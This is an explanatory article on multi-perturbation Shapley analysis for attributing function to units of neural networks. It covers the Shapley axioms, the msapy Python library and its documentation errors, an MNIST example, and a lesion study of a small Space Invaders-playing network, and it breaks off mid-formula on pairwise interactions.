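# Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis of deep networks with open-source software

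## Lesions, coalitions and the Shapley value

Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis (MSA) measures how much each part of a trained neural network contributes to what the network does. An experimenter switches off many combinations of parts, scores the network each time, and credits each part with its average effect on the score. The averaging rule comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they earn together. The idea of switching parts off comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do without it. MSA was first used in neuroscience in 2004, and since about 2020 researchers have applied it, or closely related methods, to image classifiers, a large language model and a face generator.

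A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple computing elements. The weights on the connections between these elements determine the output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, and the weights are then fixed. A "unit" is any part of a trained network that the experimenter treats as one removable piece. It can be a single neuron, a connection, a convolutional filter (a small pattern detector that an image network applies across the whole image), or an entire layer.

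Lesioning a unit means switching it off and leaving the rest of the network alone. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, set a neuron's output to zero. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, hold a filter's output at its average over a set of validation images, which stops the flow of information through the filter but preserves the average signal to the next layer. Neither team retrains the network afterwards. Ghorbani and Zou's reason is that even light retraining for every combination of lesions would take far too much computation. Arguably a better reason is that retraining changes the network, so its score would reflect what the surviving units can learn to do rather than what they do now.

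### One unit at a time

The simplest lesion experiment is single ablation. The experimenter lesions one unit in an otherwise intact network, records how far the score falls, and restores the unit before moving on to the next. A network of n units needs only n + 1 measurements, including one of the intact network. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, describe single ablation as a search for units that are necessary to a behaviour. It measures only the loss from removing each unit alone, which is what someone needs to know to delete one filter and keep all the others.

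Removing one unit at a time can understate a unit's importance. If a unit has a working backup, removing either one alone has little effect, so both seem unimportant. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) point out that deleting one element of a biological system often has little visible effect, and that in genetics the reason may be a duplicate gene or an alternative pathway.

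Single lesions can mislead even when every component is tested. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still boot. They found transistors whose loss stopped one particular game, but called the result "grossly misleading" because a transistor carries out a simple function that isn't specific to any game. This criticism partly supports disabling several transistors at once, but some of it applies to any score for a component, including MSA's. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what a unit contributes but not how.

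### From coalitions to an average

MSA needs a little notation. A coalition S is the set of units left intact in one lesion experiment, and the coalition value v(S) is the network's score in that experiment. The score can be accuracy, points in a game, or anything else that an experimenter can compute from the output. With N for the set of all units, v(N) is the score of the intact network and v(∅) the score with everything lesioned. The marginal contribution of unit i to a coalition S that lacks it is then

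$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

Single ablation measures only one of these differences for each unit, the one where S contains all the other units. But a unit has a marginal contribution to every coalition of the others, and these contributions can differ widely in size and even in sign.

The Shapley value, which Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, traces to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953, boils them down to one number. Picture the network with everything lesioned, and restore its units one by one in some order until it is whole. Each unit changes the score by some amount at the moment it comes back. Repeat this for every possible order and average the changes that came with unit i:

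$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here R ranges over all n! orderings of the n units, and S_i(R) is the set of units that come before i in R.

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) study attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another. They divide the credit for a head's effect among its three input channels: query, key and value. Instead of lesioning a channel, they feed it activations from a contrasting prompt. The three channels are the players, and they have six possible orderings. The query channel comes first in two orderings, last in two, and second in two, once after the key channel and once after the value channel. Its Shapley value is therefore a weighted sum of its marginal contributions, with weights of 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 each for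 joining the key channel alone and the value channel alone, and 1/3 for joining both. Eight coalition values per head are enough to compute the Shapley values of all three channels.

The final term in that sum is what single ablation would have measured. Its weight is one third with three units and 1/n with n units, or 0.5% for a layer of 200 neurons. The other terms measure the unit's contribution in networks that have also lost at least one other unit. Because a unit is equally likely to occupy any position in a random ordering, each coalition size gets the same total weight, so networks missing half their units count as much as networks that are almost whole. This averaging can reveal a unit whose loss would be masked by backups, but the resulting Shapley value describes the unit's role across many damaged networks, most of which nobody would use.

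### What the averaging guarantees

There are other ways to average marginal contributions. The case for Shapley's way rests on four conditions, or axioms, and a theorem that no other rule satisfies all four.

- Efficiency: the values of all the units add up to what the whole network achieves, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two units that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
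- Dummy player: a unit that never changes the score of any coalition gets zero. Ghorbani and Zou's example is a neuron whose parameters are all zero.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two scores, a unit's value is the sum of its values for each.

Ghorbani and Zou illustrate a practical use of additivity by imagining several hospitals that run the same medical model but cannot share their test data. Each hospital can compute the units' values on its own patients, and the results can then be added together.

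The names and number of the axioms vary somewhat between sources. Fakhar and Hilgetag use "additivity" for the condition that the values sum to the network's performance, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* uses only three axioms because its efficiency axiom also covers dummies. Satisfying the axioms does not show that the score or the type of lesion was a sensible choice. Changing either one changes v, and therefore the values.

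"What the whole network achieves" also needs some care. In any one ordering the score travels from v(∅) to v(N), and each step starts where the previous step ended, so the steps add up to the difference between the two. Averaging over orderings leaves that total alone:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

Saurez and colleagues write the sum this way. Kaufman and colleagues assume that v(∅) is zero, the usual convention in game theory, and Ghorbani and Zou write the total as v(N) alone. For a classifier, v(∅) can be large. If all the hidden units of a handwritten-digit classifier are lesioned, its output no longer depends on the image, so it gives the same answer every time. With ten about equally common digits, that answer is right about 10% of the time. If the intact network scores 95%, the Shapley values of its units sum to about 85 percentage points.

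Chance accuracy matters more when there are fewer classes. Ghorbani and Zou tested one network on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, where chance accuracy is a negligible 0.1%. Their second network detects gender from pictures of faces with 98.0% accuracy. A constant answer would be right roughly half the time, so about half of that accuracy can't be credited to any unit. Dividing a unit's value by 98 therefore understates its percentage share of the units' total contribution by a factor of about two.

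Many people in machine learning know the Shapley value from SHAP, the method introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). SHAP treats the features of an input as the players and divides a single prediction among them, starting from a base value that corresponds to v(∅). MSA leaves the input intact and treats the network's internal units as the players, often with performance over a set of inputs as the score.

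### Two networks with two units

Two tiny networks show which problems the Shapley value solves and which it doesn't. Each has two units, A and B, and scores 1 when intact and 0 when both units are lesioned. In the first network, either unit alone is enough to score 1, while the second needs both units and scores 0 with only one.

| | Either unit suffices | Both units needed |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0 | 0 |
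| v({A}) and v({B}) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| v({A, B}) | 1 | 1 |
| Single ablation of A and of B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Pairwise interaction | −1 | +1 |

In a network where either of two units, A and B, is enough for full performance, lesioning only one causes no loss. Single ablation therefore makes both units look useless, although the network fails when both are lesioned. The Shapley value instead averages what each unit adds when the units are restored in every possible order. In the order A, B, restoring A raises the score from 0 to 1 and restoring B adds nothing. In the order B, A, the contributions are reversed. Each unit's Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

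In the network that needs both units, ablating either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two losses add up to 2 even though the network never scores above 1. Averaging over the orderings corrects this too. The unit added second raises the score by 1, and each unit comes second in one of the two orderings, so each again gets 1/2.

The Shapley value gives credit to both units of the redundant pair, and in both networks the credits add up to the total. But every unit receives one half, so the Shapley values alone cannot distinguish two redundant units from two that are both required. This matters in practice because deleting one unit is safe if the pair is redundant but makes the network fail if both are required. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when discussing overlapping functions, and they leave the analysis of pairs to later work.

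The pairwise interaction tells the two networks apart. Kaufman and colleagues define it with three Shapley values. The first treats i and j as one compound unit, which an experimenter can only lesion or restore as a whole. The second is the value of i in a network where j stays lesioned throughout, and the third is the value of j with i lesioned throughout. The interaction is the first minus the other two:

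$$I_{ij} = \phi_{(ij)} - \phi_{i \text{ without } j} - \phi_{j \text{ without } i}$$

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the network where either unit suffices and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the network that needs both. If each unit added half a point regardless of the other, the Shapley values would again be 1/2 and 1/2, and the interaction would be 0.

With two units, a unit's Shapley value minus its single-ablation loss equals minus half the interaction. In the table, this difference is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 on the left and 1/2 − 1 = −1/2 on the right. Running both analyses on the same network is therefore informative. In a larger network, the difference combines a unit's interactions with all the other units, so it can show that the unit interacts with others but not which ones.

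The sign of the interaction also needs careful interpretation. Fakhar and Hilgetag use the terms "net-synergy" and "net-redundancy". The value is "net" because it averages over every state of the remaining units, and two units may overlap in some coalitions and cooperate in others. A negative value also does not always mean that two units do the same job. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which researchers had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans* with a laser and observed how well it moved towards various chemicals. The ASE pair was the most important for every chemical, while the ASH pair had a negative Shapley value, which means that on average the worm found its way better without it. The interaction between ASE and ASH was also negative for three of the four chemicals. Redundancy can hardly explain this, since one pair helps and the other hinders,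 and Kaufman and colleagues interpreted it as mutual suppression. A positive interaction can come from a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second lesion restores what a first one damaged. Fakhar and Hilgetag found a case of this in a game-playing network.

### Sampling the orderings

An exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, and n units have 2^n of them. Ten units have only 1,024, but a hundred have about 10^30, which is too many to evaluate. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin (2006) therefore computed exact values for a network's ten neurons but estimated those for the 100 connections between them.

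Permutation sampling is the common way out. It draws some orderings at random and averages over those. Suppose a digit classifier has three units, A, B and C, and the draw is B, C, A, with invented accuracies for the sake of the example:

1. With everything lesioned, the classifier scores 10%.
2. With B restored, it scores 25%. B gets 15 points.
3. With B and C intact, it scores 70%. C gets 45 points.
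4. With A back as well, it scores 90%. A gets 20 points.

These four measurements give one marginal contribution for each unit, because the 70% for B and C is used twice, as the end of C's step and the start of A's. Another draw, such as A, C, B, would divide the same 80 points differently. Each unit's estimate is the average of its marginal contributions over all the draws. The estimate is unbiased, so more draws bring it closer to the true Shapley value. For a given number of draws, the error depends on how much the unit's marginal contributions vary between orderings. Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm starts from the intact network and removes units one at a time, which yields the same differences.

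Fakhar and Hilgetag drew 1,000 orderings and found that larger samples gave consistent values, though they warn that other networks may need more. For interactions between pairs of connections they used only 100, because each pair requires its own Shapley analyses and 100 units form 4,950 pairs. Checking that the estimated values add up to v(N) − v(∅) does not test their accuracy, because the steps of every complete ordering add up to that total. The total will be correct even after a single draw, when the individual values may be far off.

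### Where the method came from

MSA grew out of doubts about single-lesion experiments in neuroscience. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) concluded that even simple neuronal systems must be studied with several lesions at once. A year later Alon Keinan, Claus Hilgetag, Eytan Ruppin and their co-workers began using the Shapley value, first in *Causal localization of neural function* (Keinan, Hilgetag and colleagues, 2004) and then at greater length in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004). The longer paper's test cases were a computer model of the circuit that controls a lamprey's swimming and a set of experiments that had shut down parts of cats' brains by cooling them. A companion paper, *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004),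 dealt with spatial attention in cats. The group also studied small artificial controllers, networks that steer simulated creatures around a grid in search of food. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants of MSA that could handle controllers of up to 100 elements. Hilgetag also co-authored two studies in the recent revival of MSA, the 2022 one with Fakhar and the 2025 one by Dixit and colleagues.

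Biological data were an awkward fit for this analysis because many combinations of lesions had not been tested. Kaufman and colleagues had results for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of five yeast genes, and for 31 of the 256 combinations of eight worm neuron pairs. They filled in the rest with a statistical model, which accounted for 79.6% of the variance in the yeast data when tested on experiments held back from the fit, and for 65% to 80% in the worm data. A trained network doesn't have these gaps, because its weights don't heal or change between experiments and any coalition in a random ordering can be tested with one more run on the test data. Programs such as the Python package msapy can set up these runs automatically.

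## The msapy library and how it runs an analysis

The Python package msapy runs the lesion experiments of an MSA and turns the scores into Shapley values. Kayson Fakhar and Shrey Dixit wrote it at the Institute of Computational Neuroscience in Hamburg's university hospital. Fakhar worked on both the 2022 and 2025 studies mentioned above, and Dixit worked on the 2025 study. The package's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. The package began as a tool for brain models, and its *Minimal examples of how to use MSA* still refers readers interested in explaining machine-learning models to SHAP.

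### Releases and users

Version 0.0.1 came out on 31 October 2021. According to piwheels' *msapy* page, 18 versions had come out by July 2025, only one of them that year. The latest, 1.7.4, followed in November 2026 on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. It needs Python 3.11 or newer, and the maintainers tested it on versions 3.11 to 3.14.

Few people seem to use msapy. In September 2025 the *msapy* page on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, showed 41 downloads in a month, 18 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and one other package that depended on it. In spring 2024 the site had counted 98 monthly downloads and 13 stars. Download counts are a rough measure, since they include automated installs and miss anyone who copies the code straight from GitHub. But the record of reported problems also suggests low use, since Fakhar and Dixit themselves opened five of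 the six reports. The package does have an entry, *MSA*, in the tool catalogue of EBRAINS, a European infrastructure for brain research.

One research group has done most of the work of reviving MSA through msapy. As a result, few outsiders have checked the code, and its documentation contradicts it in several places that affect results.

### From a list of units to a table

The user gives msapy a list of units and a scoring function. The units can be names, numbers, or pairs of numbers that stand for connections. The function receives a set of units, lesions them, runs the network and returns a score. Everything specific to the network is in this function, and msapy never accesses the weights itself, so the same package works for a brain model and an image classifier.

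The rest is automatic. In the version of the procedure that the README describes, msapy takes these steps:

1. It shuffles the units to draw as many random orderings as the user asked for.
2. It reads off the coalitions in each ordering. The ordering A, B, C gives the empty coalition, then A alone, then A and B, then all three. Coalitions that turn up in more than one ordering go on the list only once.
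3. For each coalition it works out the complement, which is the set of units to lesion.
4. It calls the scoring function once for each complement and stores the result.
5. It goes back through the orderings, subtracts neighbouring scores, and writes the differences into a table with one row per ordering and one column per unit. The average of a column is that unit's estimated Shapley value.

msapy's *Make combination space* page gives all eight coalitions of A, B and C as the result of a single ordering, but the code beneath it adds only the four in step 2. With many orderings and few units the distinction disappears. In the README's example, 1,000 orderings of four units produce all 16 possible coalitions, so 16 runs of the network are enough.

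Step 3 is easy to get wrong, and msapy's *Take contributions* page has a warning about it. The scoring function receives the units to switch off, not the ones to keep. A function that mixes these up still runs without an error, but it gives each coalition the score of its complement. This reverses the sign of every Shapley value, so the most useful unit looks like the most harmful.

A test in msapy's *Getting Started* guide uses four elements whose true contributions are 50, 100, 200 and −30, plus random noise. The analysis returned 50.5, 99.9, 199.6 and −30.1. This shows that the arithmetic works, but it is a weak test of MSA because the elements' contributions simply add up, so single ablation would have recovered the same numbers.

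msapy's *Working with groundtruth models* has a more useful function. It takes a list of causes and subtracts 50 points from a score of about 100 if all of them are lesioned. The example names only one cause. With two, the function becomes the redundant pair from the previous section, and MSA would credit each cause with 25 points.

### Storage, speed and types of output

The main function, `interface`, has a `lazy` option that is on by default. In lazy mode, msapy does not use the stored list of coalitions. It scores the intact network once, then goes through each ordering, lesioning the units one after another and recording how the score changes. It reuses scores within an ordering but not between orderings, so with 1,000 orderings it scores the fully lesioned network 1,000 times.

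Lazy mode saves memory, which matters when each run returns a whole image rather than one number. It also has a drawback that is easy to miss. In the code on msapy's *Interface* page, as it stood in September 2025, lazy mode finishes before the program reaches the instructions for parallel runs. A user can ask for all of a computer's cores with `n_parallel_games=-1` and still get one run at a time. Parallel runs need `lazy=False` as well:

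```python
table = msa.interface(
    elements=units,
    objective_function=score,
    n_permutations=1000,
    lazy=False,
    n_parallel_games=-1,
    random_seed=42,
)
```

The same page has timings for a scoring function that takes one second, with ten units and 1,000 orderings. One run at a time took 1,020 seconds. On 16 cores it took 63 seconds with joblib and 65 with ray, the two Python libraries that msapy can use for parallel work. For scoring functions that take less than about half a second, the overhead of parallel runs may outweigh the gain. These timings depend on storing each coalition's score, so that the function runs at most once for each of the 1,024 possible coalitions of ten units. Lazy mode would call the function 10,001 times, which would take nearly three hours, so there is little reason to leave lazy mode on when there are few units.

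The README shows `interface` returning three results, but in the documented code it returns only the table, so copying the README's line will usually fail. A random seed of 0 has no effect, because the code treats 0 as if the user had given no seed. Any whole number from 1 upwards makes the orderings repeatable.

The score can be a single number, a time series, or an array of any shape, such as an image. For a time series or an array, msapy calculates a Shapley Mode for each unit, which has the same shape as the output and contains the unit's contribution to every element of it. In msapy's *MSA TimeSeries* example, the scoring function returns the summed activity of a network at every time step, minus the activity of the lesioned nodes. Because this score is a plain sum, each node's Shapley Mode is its own activity.

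For a single score, the table keeps each unit's contribution in every ordering, so a user can see how much it varies and estimate the sampling error. For arrays, msapy keeps only a running average by default, which saves considerable memory. With 32 units, 1,000 orderings and an output of 100 by 100 pixels, the full table would hold 320 million numbers and take up about 2.6 gigabytes. To keep the individual orderings, a user has to set `save_permutations=True`. The description of this option is backwards, as the code on msapy's *Get shapley table* page shows.

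### Thirty-two neurons and a batch of digits

msapy's official notebook, *MSA on PyTorch Network trained on MNIST*, applies all this to a small image classifier. PyTorch is a widely used library for building neural networks, and MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 32 hidden neurons, and ten outputs (one per digit). After two passes through the training images, it correctly classifies 981 of a batch of 1,024 test images, or 95.8%.

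The units are the 32 hidden neurons. The notebook lesions a neuron by setting its value to zero just before its activation function. The function leaves zero unchanged, so the neuron sends nothing to the outputs. The score is accuracy on the same batch of 1,024 images every time. Using a single batch saves time but makes the score less precise, because each image accounts for about 0.1 percentage points.

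Thirty-two neurons have 4,294,967,296 coalitions, so an exact calculation is out of the question. The notebook draws 1,000 orderings. The number of runs this takes follows from the code:

| Orderings | Runs in lazy mode | Runs with stored coalitions (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,201 | about 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 32,001 | about 27,700 |
| 10,000 | 320,001 | about 256,500 |

Storing coalition results avoids only 13% of the runs at 1,000 orderings, because two random orderings of 32 neurons rarely share a coalition except near the start and the end. Single ablation would need 33 runs, so MSA takes nearly a thousand times as much computation here, about 33 million image classifications in lazy mode. This is still manageable for a network this small. The whole analysis would take a little over five minutes at a hundredth of a second per run, or almost nine hours at one second per run. Dixit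 and colleagues needed nine days for a large language model.

The result is a table with a row for each ordering and a column for each of the 32 neurons, and the notebook plots the neurons ranked by their averages. The fully lesioned network is still right about 10% of the time, so the 32 Shapley values sum to about 86 percentage points. That is an average of 2.7 points, or about 27 images, per neuron.

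Comparing these values with single ablation can give a misleading result for neuron 0. The notebook's scoring function checks whether it has received something to lesion, and Python treats the number 0 as false. Calling the function with 0 therefore returns the accuracy of the intact network, and the first neuron looks useless. MSA doesn't have this problem because msapy always passes a collection of units, even when it contains only one.

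The second half of the notebook replaces overall accuracy with ten scores, one for each digit, and plots the neurons' contributions to digits 0 and 8. The notebook calls these scores accuracy for each class, but it passes the network's answers and the correct labels to the scoring function in the wrong order. As a result, the score for digit 8 measures how many of the images that the network labels as 8 really are 8s, rather than how many of the 8s the network recognises.

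The two measures are usually close in an intact network but can differ widely in a heavily lesioned one. Suppose the fully lesioned network answers 8 every time. It recognises every 8, so it scores 100% by the second measure, and the neurons' Shapley values for that digit would add up to slightly less than zero. By the measure the notebook uses, it scores about 10%, and the values would add up to about 85 points. Both scores are legitimate, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the hidden neurons help with 8s.

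### Pairs of units and influences between them

The package also computes pairwise interactions. The function on msapy's *Network interaction 2d* page returns a symmetric matrix with one interaction for each pair of units, or only for the pairs that the user picks. It accepts only a single score and stops with an error if given a time series or several scores. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of units. The notebook's 32 neurons form 496 pairs, and each pair needs at least one analysis in which the two neurons act as one unit. At 1,000 orderings in lazy mode, these analyses alone take about 15 million runs.

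Pairwise interactions also require Shapley values for a network in which one unit is always lesioned, and `interface` has an option for this. In the documented code, the option ignores a unit numbered 0, for the same reason that a seed of 0 has no effect, so interactions involving that unit may be wrong. Numbering the units from 1 avoids this problem if the scoring function converts the numbers back.

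Another function measures how much each node of a network influences every other node. It takes each node in turn as the target, lesions combinations of the other nodes, and uses the target's activity as the score. In a chain where A drives B and B drives C, A can have a large influence on C without a direct connection. Each target needs its own analysis, but the function can process several targets in parallel, even in lazy mode.

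msapy's *Estimate causal influences* page also includes a check: the values should add up to the score of the intact network, and if they don't, the user may have drawn too few orderings. The second half of this is mistaken, because every complete ordering adds up to the same total. If a repeatable scoring function fails the check, the likeliest explanation is that the fully lesioned network doesn't score zero. The MNIST network would fail it by about 10 points with any number of orderings.

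### What the user still decides

Users still have to choose the units, the lesion, the score and the number of orderings. The maintainers' to-do list includes ready-made scoring functions, better support for graphics processors, and other estimation methods such as those in Ghorbani and Zou's separate code. For now, users have to write the lesion by hand and decide whether it sets a neuron to zero or to its mean.

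The maintainers advise users to think "twice (even three times)" about the score and to prefer one that is bounded and never negative. They also recommend deciding what happens when every unit is lesioned, and some of their examples return zero in that case. The MNIST network scores about 10% when it is run with every neuron lesioned. Returning zero instead would add those 10 points to the total and share them equally, giving each neuron about 0.3 points more. The ranking would stay the same, but neurons that contribute nothing would appear to contribute a little.

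The usual figure of 1,000 orderings is a rule of thumb that came from "random explorations" and that nobody had checked systematically, according to msapy's *Make permutation space* page. For a single score, the table can be used to check it directly. If a neuron's contribution has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across 1,000 orderings, its Shapley value has a standard error of about 0.16 points. That is small enough to distinguish the neuron from one worth a point more, but not from one worth a tenth of a point more.

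Two companion repositories contain examples of these choices in published work. MSA-XAI holds the code for the 2025 study by Dixit and colleagues, and ANNLesionAnalysis holds the code for Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network.

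## A small game-playing network lesioned one unit at a time and in combination

Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned every neuron and connection in a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders, first one at a time and then in combination. Single ablation and MSA ranked the units differently. Because the network has only 19 neurons and 51 connections, they could look for the reason in its wiring, where they found two connections that largely cancel each other out.

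### A weak player with 19 neurons

In Space Invaders, the player moves a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots descending aliens for points and tries to avoid their fire. A separate program crops each frame, reduces it to 2,679 black or white pixels and compresses these into six numbers. The network receives only these numbers, for two frames at a time, because one frame doesn't show which way a laser beam is travelling. It therefore has 12 input neurons, with negative labels such as −1 and −4. Six output neurons stand for the six possible actions, and the most active one determines what the player does. The remaining neuron is a single hidden one between the inputs and the outputs, according to the diagram on the course site neuro4ml.

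An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the network's wiring. It starts with random connections between inputs and outputs, has 128 networks play the game, and breeds the next generation from the best 30%, randomly changing both the connections and their weights. Connections can loop back, so a neuron's output can become one of its own inputs a moment later. Fakhar and Hilgetag ran the algorithm 32 times and picked the network with the highest score, 1,300 points.

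That network averaged only 337 points over the games that followed. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky games, which probably explains much of the drop. Random play averages 148 points and a human player 1,652, so the network closes about an eighth of the gap between them. It did learn something, since its average fell to 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it noise instead of the game, and to 129 when they shuffled its weights.

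### Half a million games and a million games

Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned a connection by stopping it from passing on any signal, and a neuron by doing the same to every connection into or out of it. The weights stayed fixed throughout. For single ablation, they collected 512 scores per lesion, each the average of 16 games. That comes to 8,192 games per unit, or about 570,000 for all 70 neurons and connections.

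MSA used 1,000 orderings of the neurons and another 1,000 of the connections. These produced about 70,000 combinations of lesions, and the network played 16 games with each, or roughly 1.1 million games in all. That was only about twice as many games as single ablation needed, whereas in the MNIST notebook MSA took nearly a thousand times as much computation. The gap was smaller here because Space Invaders scores are noisy. Single ablation has to repeat the same lesion many times to get a reliable average, but MSA can use its games to test different combinations and still average out the noise at the end.

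Fakhar and Hilgetag write that the Shapley values add up to the intact network's 337 points, so a unit with a value of 80 would account for 23% of the performance. This is true only if the network scores zero with everything lesioned, and they don't report that score.

One of the controls suggests that the score with every connection cut is well above zero. The researchers repeated the MSA of the connections while feeding the network noise, and no connection made a considerable contribution. The values in that analysis have to add up to 175 minus the score with every connection cut, so if they are all close to zero, that score is probably not far from 175. This inference is rough because 51 small values could still have a substantial sum. A network with no working connections plays the same way whether its inputs carry noise or the game, so the same score applies to the main analysis. The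 values there would then add up to about 160 points rather than 337, and a unit with a value of 80 points would account for about half of the total, though the rankings would stay the same.

### Where the rankings disagree

| | Single ablation | MSA |
|---|---|---|
| Most important neurons | −1 and −9 | 0, followed by many with smaller values |
| Neuron 0 | almost no effect | ranked first |
| Neurons that lower the score | 4 and −5 | −4 |
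| Most important connection | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Other important connections | −1 → 4 and −9 → 2 | −1 → 4 |
| Connection −4 → 0 | almost no effect | large negative value |

The two methods rank the neurons differently, but in both analyses most neurons and connections contribute little, so the network's performance depends on a small set of units. Both methods also rank the connection from neuron 0 to itself first. Their results differ for neuron 0 as a whole and for the connection that brings it the signal from input −4.

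The single-ablation results look contradictory even without MSA. Cutting neuron 0's self-connection does more damage than cutting any other connection, but lesioning neuron 0, which cuts that self-connection and ten others, barely changes the score. Fakhar and Hilgetag concluded that they needed to lesion several units at once to make sense of this.

Neuron 4 shows a similar pattern, which the paper does not explain. The connection from −1 to 4 is among the most important in both analyses, but lesioning neuron 4, which also cuts that connection, improves the score. Neuron 4 represents moving right while firing, one of the actions the network chooses most often. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the player does badly when this neuron stays active without the right information, and does better when another action replaces this one altogether.

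### Why the player freezes

Neuron 0 is the "no action" output, so the cannon neither moves nor fires when this neuron is the most active. Input −4 raises its activity, while an inhibitory self-connection lowers it. In the intact network, this self-inhibition keeps neuron 0's activity low, so the network selects other actions. Neuron 4 is the most active output particularly often, and input −1 is one of its main sources of activity.

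When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the self-connection, the signal from input −1 faded during the game, and the activity of neuron 4 faded with it. Input −4 tended to be strong when input −1 was weak, and with no feedback to suppress it, neuron 0 took over. The player stopped moving and scored far fewer points.

Cutting the connection from −4 as well restores the score, because neuron 0 then has too little input to take over. Cutting only that connection makes no difference, because the self-connection was already suppressing its effect. Lesioning all of neuron 0 cuts both connections, which is why it does so little harm.

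The recovery after the second cut is a paradoxical lesion effect. The best-known case is the Sprague effect. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* describes how damage to the cortex impaired visual attention in cats, and a second lesion in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, reversed the impairment. There are also a few human cases. In one patient, damage to the right parietal cortex caused neglect of the left side of the visual field, and a later lesion near the front of the left hemisphere reversed it.

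One proposed explanation is that the second lesion removes inhibition from a competing region. Plasticity, the brain's ability to change its own connections, may also help, and *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* simulates how a second lesion could promote it. The weights in the game-playing network never changed, so plasticity can't have been involved there. Fakhar and Hilgetag showed that inhibition between competing units is enough to produce the effect, but their result doesn't show how much of the effect in animals comes from the same cause.

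The paper gives neuron 0's rule for combining its inputs as "max", which doesn't quite fit this explanation. If that means the neuron takes the largest of its weighted inputs, a negative self-connection couldn't cancel a positive signal from −4, because the maximum would still be the positive signal. A rule that takes the input with the largest magnitude, whatever its sign, would work. The choice of rule affects the account of how the self-connection suppresses neuron 0, but not the lesion results, because Fakhar and Hilgetag measured the scores directly.

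Deleting the connection from −4 would have solved the problem more directly, but evolution kept it and added a second connection to counteract it. Fakhar and Hilgetag call this costly and sub-optimal. It happened even though they had set the probability of removing a connection (0.6) slightly higher than that of adding one (0.5). They analysed only one of their 32 evolved networks, so it is hard to say how often evolution would do the same again. They could have looked for similar pairs in the other 31, which would have been an obvious place to check.

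### The same mechanism as a two-unit game

A simplified version of the mechanism needs only two units, the self-connection L (for loop) and the connection D (for drive) from −4 to 0. The player freezes and scores 0 only if L is missing and D is intact. Otherwise it plays normally and scores 1.

| Intact connections | Score |
|---|---|
| L and D | 1 |
| L only | 1 |
| D only | 0 |
| neither | 1 |

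Single ablation starts from the intact network. Removing L leaves only D and the score drops from 1 to 0, so L gets 1. Removing D leaves only L and the score stays at 1, so D gets 0. This is a simplified version of the single-ablation results for the two connections.

The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which L and D can return. If L comes first, the score is 1 before it returns, 1 afterwards, and still 1 when D joins it, so neither connection changes anything. If D comes first, it lowers the score from 1 to 0, and L then raises it back to 1. The averages are

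$$\phi_L = \frac{0 + 1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \phi_D = \frac{0 - 1}{2} = -\frac{1}{2}.$$

The two values add up to zero because the score is 1 both with everything intact and with everything lesioned. D has a negative value even though removing it from the intact network wouldn't improve the score. D lowers the score only when L is already lesioned, and the Shapley value includes those cases too.

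The game explains why MSA gives the connection from −4 a large negative value, but not why MSA ranks neuron 0 first. Lesioning neuron 0 cuts both L and D. In the game, the score is 1 whether both are cut or both are intact, so neuron 0 has a value of zero by either method.

The full network has the same problem. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the importance of neuron 0 to its self-connection. But in the analysis of the neurons, the self-connection is present whenever neuron 0 is, so no coalition contains the harmful combination of an intact input from −4 and a missing self-connection. Neuron 0's high value must therefore come from something else it does when other neurons are missing. The negative value of neuron −4 is easier to explain, though the explanation would still need a test. When −1 is missing, for example, neuron 4 may be too weak to compete, and the signal from −4 could then let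 neuron 0 win even with its self-connection in place.

### Which pairs interact

A single value per connection can't show that L and D depend on each other. To find such pairs, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the interaction measure that Kaufman and colleagues had applied to worm neurons: the Shapley value of two units joined into one, minus the value of each unit while the other stays lesioned. These three values come from games with the same number of units, and they give each coalition of the remaining units the same weight. They therefore combine into a single average:

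$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} w(S)\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

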